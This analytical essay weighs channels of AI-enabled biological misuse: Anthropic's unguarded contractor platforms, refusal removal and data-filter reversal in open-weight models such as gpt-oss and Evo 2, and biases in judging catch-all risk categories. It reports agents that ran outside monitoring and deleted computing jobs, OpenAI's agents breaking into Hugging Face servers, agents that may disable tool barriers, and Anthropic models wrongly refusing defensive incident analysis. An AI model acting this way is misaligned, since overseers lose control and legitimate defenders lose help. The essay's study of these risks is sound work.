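Other failures in the August report suggest that protections at Anthropic can stop working for a long time before anyone notices. The company misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. In another case, an employee's AI agents ran outside all monitoring because of old instructions, and staff found out only because one agent deleted many computing jobs. Neither failure involved biology, but as with the contractor gap, no warning reached the people responsible.

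In the same report, Anthropic also raised a second rating from "very low" to "low", for the risk that models act harmfully against their developers' wishes. It did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) explains. METR's external review covered this part of the report, but not the contractor gap or the search with Sonnet 5. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the whole report, but Constantin notes that it had not done so.

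### Estimates by step, but not by channel

The August report does contain some probabilities for biological risk. They concern novel weapons, and thezvi sets them out.

| Step | Anthropic's range |
|---|---|
| A given well-resourced actor attempts to develop such a weapon | 1% to 10% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| Someone uses or accidentally releases the finished weapon | 5% to 20% per decade |

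Multiplying the three steps gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Ten such actors would give the overall range that thezvi quotes, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The upper end of that overall range is about 0.2% a year.

He considers several of these figures too low. He would expect large states to try more often than this if they believed they could succeed, and he thinks the history of accidents makes 5% to 20% far too low for the last step. He also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. Because the whole model is so uncertain, he is suspicious of an upper end as low as 0.2% a year. Even so, he thinks a risk of 2% per decade is very important to contain.

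These estimates follow the weapon from attempt to use and don't distinguish between actors who got AI help through a jailbreak, a stolen model or a contractor's account. thezvi, Constantin and ai.rud.is report no probability for any individual channel. The one channel that ai.rud.is singles out involves an exempt customer's AI agent that browses the internet. An attacker could try to hijack the agent by prompt injection (planting instructions in material that it reads) and have it work on a weapon. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help this way.

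Part of its reasoning is economic, according to ai.rud.is. Criminals who could reliably hijack agents would have a strong incentive to use them for ordinary work, because they would get expensive computing for free. Nobody is known to have done this on a significant scale, so it is probably hard. This argument is sensible for large operations, but less convincing for an attacker who needs to hijack only one agent for a few weeks and does not care whether the method is profitable.

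Without figures for each channel, it was hard to estimate how much the contractor gap added to the risk. Anthropic rated the risk in words, so it could only account for the gap by choosing a different word. With a pathway model, it could have added a term for the contractors or raised the chance that an attempt yields useful help, and readers could have seen how much the total changed.

### One model behind different guards

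Anthropic deliberately gives the same model different safeguards, as with Fable and Mythos, so the protection depends on how a person reaches the model. Each access route also adds settings that someone can get wrong.

Anthropic made such a mistake on a public product too. To make distillation harder, it has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that Fable 5 produces between the steps of a task. For a few days after the launch, a bug made this less effective in one of the places people could use the model. The gap on the contractor platforms lasted eleven months. The many people who look for jailbreaks to earn Anthropic's bounties would not have helped much there, because they try to defeat safeguards that are running and presumably had no access to those platforms.

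Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than intended. These controls apply to Anthropic's internal use of its models, so they may not cover contractors at outside vendors.

The most direct check is to send the same test prompts to every platform, as Anthropic already does across its own service and the cloud platforms. This test does not depend on the logs, because the tester can see whether the model answers. It would probably have exposed the missing guard on the contractor platforms on the first day.

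However, it works only on platforms that somebody thinks to include, and in February Anthropic was not thinking of the feedback platforms as a place where misuse could happen. It would therefore be safer to start from the servers that run the model than from a list of products, and to identify and test every system that sends those servers requests.

Other developers also use contractors to rate their models' answers and could have similar gaps. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to prompt those developers to check. When Constantin wrote about the report in August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

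## Open-weight models changed by fine-tuning

Anthropic could close the gap on its contractor platforms because the models ran on servers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control at release. Anyone can then run the model much as a thief would run stolen weights, without a classifier guard, monitoring or an account the developer could shut down. If the model proves dangerous, the developer can stop distributing it but cannot recall the copies people already have.

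Refusal training is the main safeguard that comes with a downloaded open-weight model, and users can remove it. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, tested several open-weight models with colleagues. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she reports that the models' abilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She also considers information from a model only one small step towards an attack, since the attacker would still have to obtain materials and build, test and release a weapon.

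### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

Fine-tuning can make a model willing to share what it already knows much more easily than it can teach the model something new. Refusal training changes how a model responds to dangerous questions but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring the answers back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make open models resist tampering and found that fine-tuning could consistently undo them within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights. A company can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless documents.

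Teaching a model new biology requires relevant data and enough expertise to tell whether the training worked, and a novice may have neither. The importance of this channel therefore depends heavily on the model's capabilities at release. Its refusals are only a minor obstacle if it can already help someone build a weapon. Otherwise, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which might be nearly as hard as finding an expert.

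In the pathway model described earlier, removing refusals raises *g*, the probability that an attempt yields useful help, up to a limit set by the AI model's knowledge, and adding knowledge raises that limit. An analyst who estimated *g* from how often the released model refuses would greatly underestimate it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of several earlier open models had estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It altered the larger model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity,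 and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its general abilities, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology.

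The altered model scored much higher than the released one on many biological tests. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing, which suggests that the attempt to add biological skill contributed less. The model remained worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biological tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests and found the two models about equal on average. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High.

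The comparison with other open models was closer. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. In SecureBio's tests, the altered version scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available.

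OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far gpt-oss stood out. This makes it a cautious basis for deciding whether to release gpt-oss. However, the study did not show how dangerous the rivals, which were already available to everyone, could become if the same attacker fine-tuned them.

The result for the High threshold is harder to interpret. OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps novices, but no novices took part in the study. The tests compared the fine-tuned model's scores with those of o3 and human experts. Because o3 was just below the High threshold, a model that matches it could itself be close to the threshold. A comparison with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had treated as High the month before, would therefore have been useful.

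Wallace and colleagues list further reasons why an attacker might do better than they did. Their specialist data were limited, their software tools were simple, and they did not try to put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance. An attacker might also do worse, because few have OpenAI's training methods and staff. The study is most informative about a capable, well-funded group, and its results are closer to an upper bound on what a novice could do. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in the outcome, although SecureBio's participation offers some reassurance.

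Comparing each release only with existing models allows small increases in risk to add up. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 80 on some test, the best open model scores 60, and developers consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than 3 points. Seven releases in a row that each add 3 points would take open models to 81, yet every developer could truthfully claim that its own marginal risk was small. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. They also expect that, at the current pace, even small open models may eventually reach High.

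### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer could try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training stage, and even a more elaborate version of the filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

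The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge but much worse on questions about hazardous biology. They scored no better than chance on those questions when the format made guessing harder. They also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with the best earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after the model has learned it.

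Filtering helps less when the user can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, and a model with web search can find such passages itself. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search, so the model adds less in these cases. This argument is good for single facts but weaker if the model mainly helps by combining many papers and explaining how they apply to the user's problem. Another type of safeguard made it harder for the models to use supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards the team tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

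Researchers disagree somewhat about how much protection this gives. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already had suitable data and the skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but believe the data may not be. The research datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and these were fairly harmless proxies. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. On this view, filtering mainly stops people who lack expertise, the group developers worry about most with known weapons.

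Reducing biological data had no clear effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss, in apparent contrast to these results. The company filtered hazardous text from the training data and roughly halved the amount of several biological datasets. Gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability that had not undergone the same reduction in biological data. The most likely explanation is that a model can still learn a fact from half as many documents, so halving a subject's share of the data is very different from removing it. The two models may also have differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data.

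It is unclear how well their results apply to today's best models. They tested small models with multiple-choice questions, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Encouragingly, Maiwald and colleagues cite two other teams who found that filtering had a greater effect in larger language models, up to 5 billion parameters. But leading open models are much larger, and no published experiment of this kind has tested one.

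### Evo 2 and other biological models

Filtering training data is especially important for specialised biological models, which make predictions about proteins or DNA. Developers usually publish their weights, and most of these models have no refusals to remove because they do not hold conversations. The best-studied example is Evo 2, a DNA model built by the Arc Institute, the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes plants and animals, including humans.

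Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, studied whether fine-tuning could restore what the developers had tried to leave out. They trained one copy of Evo 2 on harmful viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then tested how well both copies and the original could predict which mutations would help a virus evade immunity, using a virus absent from the training data of all three. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

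| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original Evo 2 | About 0.5 |
| Control copy | About 0.5 |
| Copy trained on human-infecting viruses | 0.59 |
| A specialised public tool | 0.8 |

So fine-tuning restored a modest ability, and a specialised tool that made better predictions was already available. Black and colleagues note that one altered model might be useful for many more tasks than a specialised tool. They did not test whether the altered model could generate viral sequences, which would be a more worrying ability than prediction.

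Their other main test was less conclusive. The altered copy was somewhat better than the original at predicting the genomes of twelve viruses held back from fine-tuning, but its lead over the control copy was not statistically significant. With only twelve genomes, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, so they may have underestimated what a better-equipped attacker could achieve.

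It was also impossible to tell how much of the missing ability the fine-tuning had restored, because nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training their own protein models with and without viral data, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

Filtering made a bigger difference to the larger models. As the unfiltered models grew, they became better at predicting the effects of mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models achieved 99% of this improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. The loss varied widely between virus families, and in the largest model there was only one family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had reduced this ability.

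Fine-tuning on the withheld data then restored the lost performance almost completely, using about $80 of computing for the largest model. Increasing model size 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, multiplied the cost by 30 to 80. If this trend continued, which nobody has tested, fine-tuning a model a hundred times larger would cost around $10,000 to $70,000. That might deter a lone hobbyist but not an organised group. These figures assume that the attacker has the withheld data, which are public for many known viruses.

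*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a collaboration that found harmful knowledge could persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques could recover it.

The skill needed to alter these models is falling too. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no previous experience in biology, repeated part of the Evo 2 result in March 2026 with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The work took a weekend and cost about $760. The altered model predicted the genomes used in its training much better than before, but the improvement on other viral genomes was not statistically significant.

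Claude Code did not refuse any part of the work, so Anthropic's safeguards on its own model did not prevent someone from using it to weaken a safeguard on another. Righetti and colleagues believe that the present danger is low, since other public models already outperform the altered Evo 2. They also acknowledge that Lukosiute's experience in AI helped, and that she could use published material that was unavailable for the original study. The experiment had no comparison group working without an agent, so it cannot show how much of the speed was due to Claude.

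Evo 2's developers at least considered the risk before release, which is unusual. According to Righetti and colleagues, more than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to safety testing for biological models, but developers have run such tests for fewer than 2.5% of releases. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis of 57 leading biological tools in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's usefulness for misuse and its accessibility, although one would be expected if developers routinely restricted their more dangerous tools.

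### How long one company's guards last

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on this index. The gap is 8 points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

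The lag depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity as of October 2026, when the leading one was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. They were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. None of these figures measures biological ability. Public tests may also overstate the ability of some open models, if their developers have tuned them to do well on those tests.

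Suppose nevertheless that the lag in biology is four to seven months. OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025, so open models would have reached a similar level between November 2025 and February 2026. After that, OpenAI's safeguards could still have made its own model harder to misuse, but they could not have kept the same level of help from someone able to alter an open model.

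This calculation is rough. OpenAI's decision was precautionary, so the model may not have crossed the threshold, and an open model with the same overall score could be weaker in biology because its developer filtered the data. Running a very large model privately also requires expensive hardware. But if the lag is about this short, one company's safeguards mainly protect the last few months of progress. They delay access to each new capability, and how much that helps depends on whether governments and others use the time to prepare.

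As open models catch up with Anthropic's, a failure of Anthropic's safeguards adds less to the total risk, because an attacker has a good alternative. Anthropic's marginal risk could therefore fall while the total risk rises.

The protection would last longer if open developers tested their models and withheld dangerous ones, but their practices vary. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and ran its worst-case test. Maiwald and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma as models with filtered training data. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers who mentioned such filtering did not explain precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked.

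It is unclear whether Moonshot or Z.ai ran a test comparable to OpenAI's before releasing Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are among the strongest open models of late 2026. A good test by one developer does not protect against another developer's model, and an attacker can choose whichever model is most useful. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says Kimi K3 is behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models in certain areas.

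### Hosted fine-tuning, distillation and agents

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer supplies training examples and can use the resulting model, but never receives its weights. The developer can therefore inspect the examples, test the new model before deploying it and keep a classifier guard running on it. Inspecting the examples is not enough, because even harmless ones can weaken the model's refusals. A separate guard should be less affected, since the customer's training does not change it. Hosted fine-tuning becomes much more dangerous if the developer forgets to run the guard on customised models, which would be the same kind of mistake Anthropic made on its contractor platforms.

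Distillation, or training a new model on a guarded model's answers, adds to the open-weight channel if the developer publishes the new model's weights. If Chinese laboratories distill models on the scale that Anthropic alleges, this may also help explain why open models stay so close behind closed ones. A guard that blocks answers about dangerous biology would keep them out of the training data, but it would still let through the many harmless answers that can teach a model to reason better.

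Some evidence conflicts with Anthropic's finding that such answers can also pass on dangerous biological abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used distillation on filtered data as a safeguard, and the resulting models robustly lacked the unwanted ability. Those models had at most 500 million parameters, far fewer than any model that could help much with a weapon, so Anthropic's result is probably more relevant if others can reproduce it.

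AI agents offer a way around restrictions on specialised biological tools. Some developers make their tools available only to approved users or withhold some of the tools' capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, collected experts' concerns about such restrictions in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026). The experts thought agents might increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, restore abilities that developers had filtered out, or find an alternative tool. The Forum also cites experiments suggesting that barriers built into individual tools are not enough on their own, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

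These are mostly judgements about what agents may soon do, though Lukosiute's weekend with Evo 2 is a small example of restoring a filtered ability. How far the problem extends probably depends on whether the necessary data are public. Righetti and colleagues note that three graduate students took four months to build an open model that matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure. They also estimate that training the earlier AlphaFold 2 cost only about $1 million, but that model relied on a public database of protein structures that had taken decades and about $12 billion to create. An agent that writes excellent code can reduce the work of training a model more easily than the work of collecting such data. Rebuilding a tool may soon be easy if the data are public, but otherwise the agent would need someone to run the experiments.

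### The dispute over open release

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA but not Anthropic, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The signatories accepted that the models have "real and distinct risks", as CBS News reports, but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let people find and fix weaknesses, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'.

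A recent incident illustrates the argument about defence by showing that safeguards can block defenders when they cannot distinguish them from attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of the investigation.

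This argument applies less clearly to biology. A company can often fix a software flaw within hours of finding it, but a vaccine takes time to test and manufacture even with a better model. Defenders in biology also tend to be laboratories and public agencies, which a developer could vet and admit to a closed model more easily than it could vet every small software company. But vetting leaves out scientists who are in certain countries or have no recognised institution, and it lets a few companies decide who can do advanced research.

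The benefits for research are more concrete. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes how scientists fine-tuned the model to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses could one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The scientists relied on the same freedom to alter the model that worries its critics. Black and colleagues, who support stronger safeguards, acknowledge that limiting what such models can do with viruses may also hinder vaccine design.

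Supporters of open release can also argue that the marginal risk is small. OpenAI reached this conclusion about gpt-oss, and RAND emphasises how many practical barriers remain once someone has the information. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although it helped a little with intermediate steps. In another study, limited to digital tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory result is more reassuring, but if open models lag by four to seven months, the best of them have since overtaken the models it tested.

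The main argument for restricting open weights is that a mistaken release can't be undone. A developer that discovers a new danger in a hosted model can add a guard. Anthropic could find and ban the scientists in its September cases because they were using its servers. Had they used a private copy of an open model, nobody would have known. Supporters of openness can reply that closed models are not secure either, as the contractor gap showed. Guerra similarly observes that developers should expect someone to find a way around any single safeguard. But Anthropic could close its gap, which nobody can do once a model's weights are published.

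Restricting model weights also works only if the restriction covers the best available models. If one developer withholds its weights while another publishes an equally capable model, the first loses the benefits of openness and prevents little harm. Forecasters have considered a scenario in which developers keep their weights closed, but no single company can make that happen.

The most useful measurement would be a laboratory trial of novices that separated marginal from absolute risk. One group would have only the internet, another would also have the best existing open model with its refusals removed, and a third would instead have the proposed new model, also with its refusals removed. If neither AI group did better than the internet group, there would be a good case for release. If only the third group did much better, the developer should keep the new model closed. If both AI groups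 did much better, and by the same amount, withholding the new model would achieve little, but there would be strong reason to worry about open models in general and to strengthen physical barriers, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The results of a trial like this would still depend on how well the researchers altered the models, so it would help to know how hard it is to add missing knowledge. Computing costs are low for the small models tested so far, but it is not yet known how long people with different skills take to find suitable data and use them successfully, with and without a coding agent. If this remains hard for novices, filtering training data could make open release considerably safer. But if an agent can do most of the work, filtering will offer much less protection, and it will matter more who can obtain the data.

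Policymakers would also need a measure of the lag in biology specifically, because a two-year delay would give them much more time to prepare than a four-month one. Nobody seems to have measured how much defensive and medical research requires open weights. Researchers could estimate this by sampling projects that used open models and checking how many could have done the same work through vetted access to a closed model.

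## Experiments on how people judge "all other causes"

A survey question about the channels of biological misuse can list only a few, so its writer will usually name the best known and add "other". "Other" then has to cover leaked keys, altered open-weight models and whatever nobody has thought of. Psychologists have studied how people judge such catch-all categories since the 1970s, mostly with questions about broken-down cars and hospital patients. They found that people tend to give "other" too small a share when the list is short.

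### The fault tree experiment

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees for hazards with little accident history, such as nuclear power. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that fails to start and tested whether people would notice missing branches.

College students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. One group saw six named branches plus "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the named branches plus "all other problems". Everyone read a warning that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

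A student who noticed that a short tree was missing branches would have added their share to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the average answers.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Tree with battery, fuel and engine (29 students) | Tree with starting, ignition and mischief (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Deleted |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Deleted |
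| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Deleted |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Deleted | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Deleted | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Deleted | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "Other" if it had absorbed the deleted causes | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the tree with battery, fuel and engine, the share given to "other" should have grown sixfold but did not quite double. Students put only 16% of the deleted causes' share in "other" and spread the rest over the causes they could see. The results from the two short trees are also inconsistent. Students who saw the battery tree left at most 14% for starting, ignition and mischief combined, while students who saw those three causes named gave them 77%.

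The figures in the last row come from the answers of the students who saw the full tree, not from a count of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that the answers were inconsistent, but not which was closest to the truth.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the battery tree. The share they assigned to "other" rose from 6.0% with the full tree to 21.5% with the battery tree, when it should have reached 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because "other" absorbed 41% of the missing share in the mechanics' answers, compared with 16% in the students' answers to the same tree. The groups were small, but an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* had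 a similar result. People who knew more about the subject still failed to adjust fully, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less.

A second study replicated the students' results. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This suggests that showing experts a short list first can lower even their direct estimates of the total risk.

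### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation for results like these. In the standard theory of probability, a probability belongs to an event, however someone describes it. In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is then

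P(A, not B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, or spelling out what it includes, usually increases its support. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but people tend to judge the longer version more probable. The longer version may remind them of causes they had forgotten or draw their attention to causes they already knew.

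In an invented example, an expert's support is 60 for jailbreaks, 30 for exemptions and 10 for "other", so "other" gets 10%. An analyst then unpacks "other" into stolen weights (8), altered open models (12), leaked keys (5) and a remaining "other" (5). These four add up to 30 out of a new total of 120, or 25%. The share for jailbreaks falls from 60% to 50%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about attackers.

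Tversky and Koehler later tested the theory on doctors with two other researchers (Redelmeier et al., 1995, *Probability Judgment in Medicine*). They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors judged the probabilities of two possible diagnoses and "none of the above". The others judged the same two, three more, and "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

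The researchers also described a heart attack patient to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each about only one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. Their average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each group gave extra weight to the outcome it was asked about, and its average was higher than the frequency reported in the medical literature. Forgetting cannot explain this result, because every physician knows that all four outcomes can happen.

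So naming a possibility can stop people from overlooking it but can also make them overestimate it. An analyst who asks a different specialist about each channel of misuse should expect the sum of their estimates to be too high.

The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students judged the same patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78%, and a separate group judged the chance of dying at 21%, for a total of 99%. People therefore overestimate a specific possibility when the question leaves its alternatives vague, rather than overestimating whatever they are asked about.

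Unpacking also affected decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a head scan. 20% said they would when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four other conditions.

### The pull towards equal shares

The way a question divides up the possibilities can also affect people's judgement. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the categories offered, a bias they call partition dependence. They attribute this to people starting with the same probability for every category and then adjusting too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision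 analysis showed it.

The wording of a question can suggest how to divide up the possibilities, even when it doesn't list them. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman give the example that "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities and a starting point of one half, while "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of one seventh. In experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged the applicant's chance of getting a job. The median answer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with wording that suggested a comparison among all the candidates.

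Ding and Feldman repeated several of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found a weaker version of the effect in most of the probability questions, including the one about the job applicant. They found no consistent support for it in one of the probability questions, or when people chose between two rewards. The pull towards equal shares is probably real, but smaller and more dependent on context than the original results implied.

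*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judgement as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief in equal shares. A simplified version, with *n* categories and a weight *w* on equal shares, is

judged share = (1 − w) × believed share + w × 1/n

A hypothetical judge believes that "other" deserves 10% but gives 40% weight to an equal split across categories. The judge would assign "other" 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 33.3%, or about 19%, when there are three categories, and 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 12.5%, or 11%, when there are eight. This is a simplification, because real people do not apply a fixed weight, and a longer list would normally take some causes out of "other", so the believed share would fall too.

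The pull toward an equal share raises the estimate for "other" when the judge believes it deserves less than that share and lowers it when the judge believes it deserves more. On a list of three, a judge who believed that "other" deserved 50% would give it only 43%.

### When the two effects conflict

When a list is short, people tend to overlook causes that fall under "other", which makes their estimate too low. But a short list also gives "other" a large equal share, which can make the estimate too high. Suppose the judge in the example believes "other" deserves 10% but reports 19% because of the pull towards equal shares. If "other" should get 30%, and the judge believed 10% only because most of the hidden causes didn't come to mind, the pull corrects part of the mistake. If 10% was right, the reported 19% is nearly twice what it should be. The analyst sees 19% either way, so no standard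 correction to "other" will work.

Lengthening the list doesn't always improve the estimate, because judges tend toward giving every line an equal share. Suppose the analyst gives the same judge a list of eight categories: jailbreaks, exemptions, five named channels that used to be part of "other", and what remains of "other". If the judge still believes that the last six deserve only 10% in total, the judge will assign them 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 75%, or 36%. Splitting jailbreaks into three types, as Anthropic's list does, has the opposite effect because jailbreaks then take up three lines.

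The fault tree results put a rough limit on how much of the effect comes from equal shares. Cutting the tree from seven categories to four reduces the combined equal share of the deleted causes and "other" from four sevenths to one quarter, a fall of 32 percentage points. If people put weight *w* on equal shares, their judged total for these causes should fall by *w* times 32 points, and they should give each branch of the full tree at least *w*/7. The students gave mischief only 5.1%, so *w* was at most about 36%, and equal shares can explain at most about 11 points of the actual falls, which were 33 and 38 points. For the mechanics, the same calculation explains at most 6 points of a 23-point fall.

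If the mixture formula is roughly right, the pull towards equal shares accounts for at most about a third of the students' error.

### Disputes over the cause

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people give too little to "other" when causes are deleted from a fault tree. The first is availability, which means that the deleted causes do not come easily to mind. The second is ambiguity about what the categories cover. For example, someone might count a loose cable between the battery and the starter as a battery problem, and so put it under a branch that is still visible. The third is credibility, which means that people trust the tree and assume it includes the main causes. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed how people came up with causes.

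If the list's credibility partly explains the effect, some of the "bias" is sensible. Someone who knows little about cars can learn from a list that appears to come from an expert, and would be right to give the listed causes more weight.

Redelmeier and colleagues accept that a question can convey information in this way, but do not think this fully explains their results. They point out that the medical students' estimates for survival and death added up to 99%, whereas people who took each question as a hint should have overestimated both. This is not very persuasive, because people learn little from being asked whether a patient will survive. Their other replies are better. The physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so they had no reason to think that theirs was special. In some earlier experiments outside medicine, respondents knew that the researchers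 had chosen at random which possibility to mention, and unpacking still had an effect.

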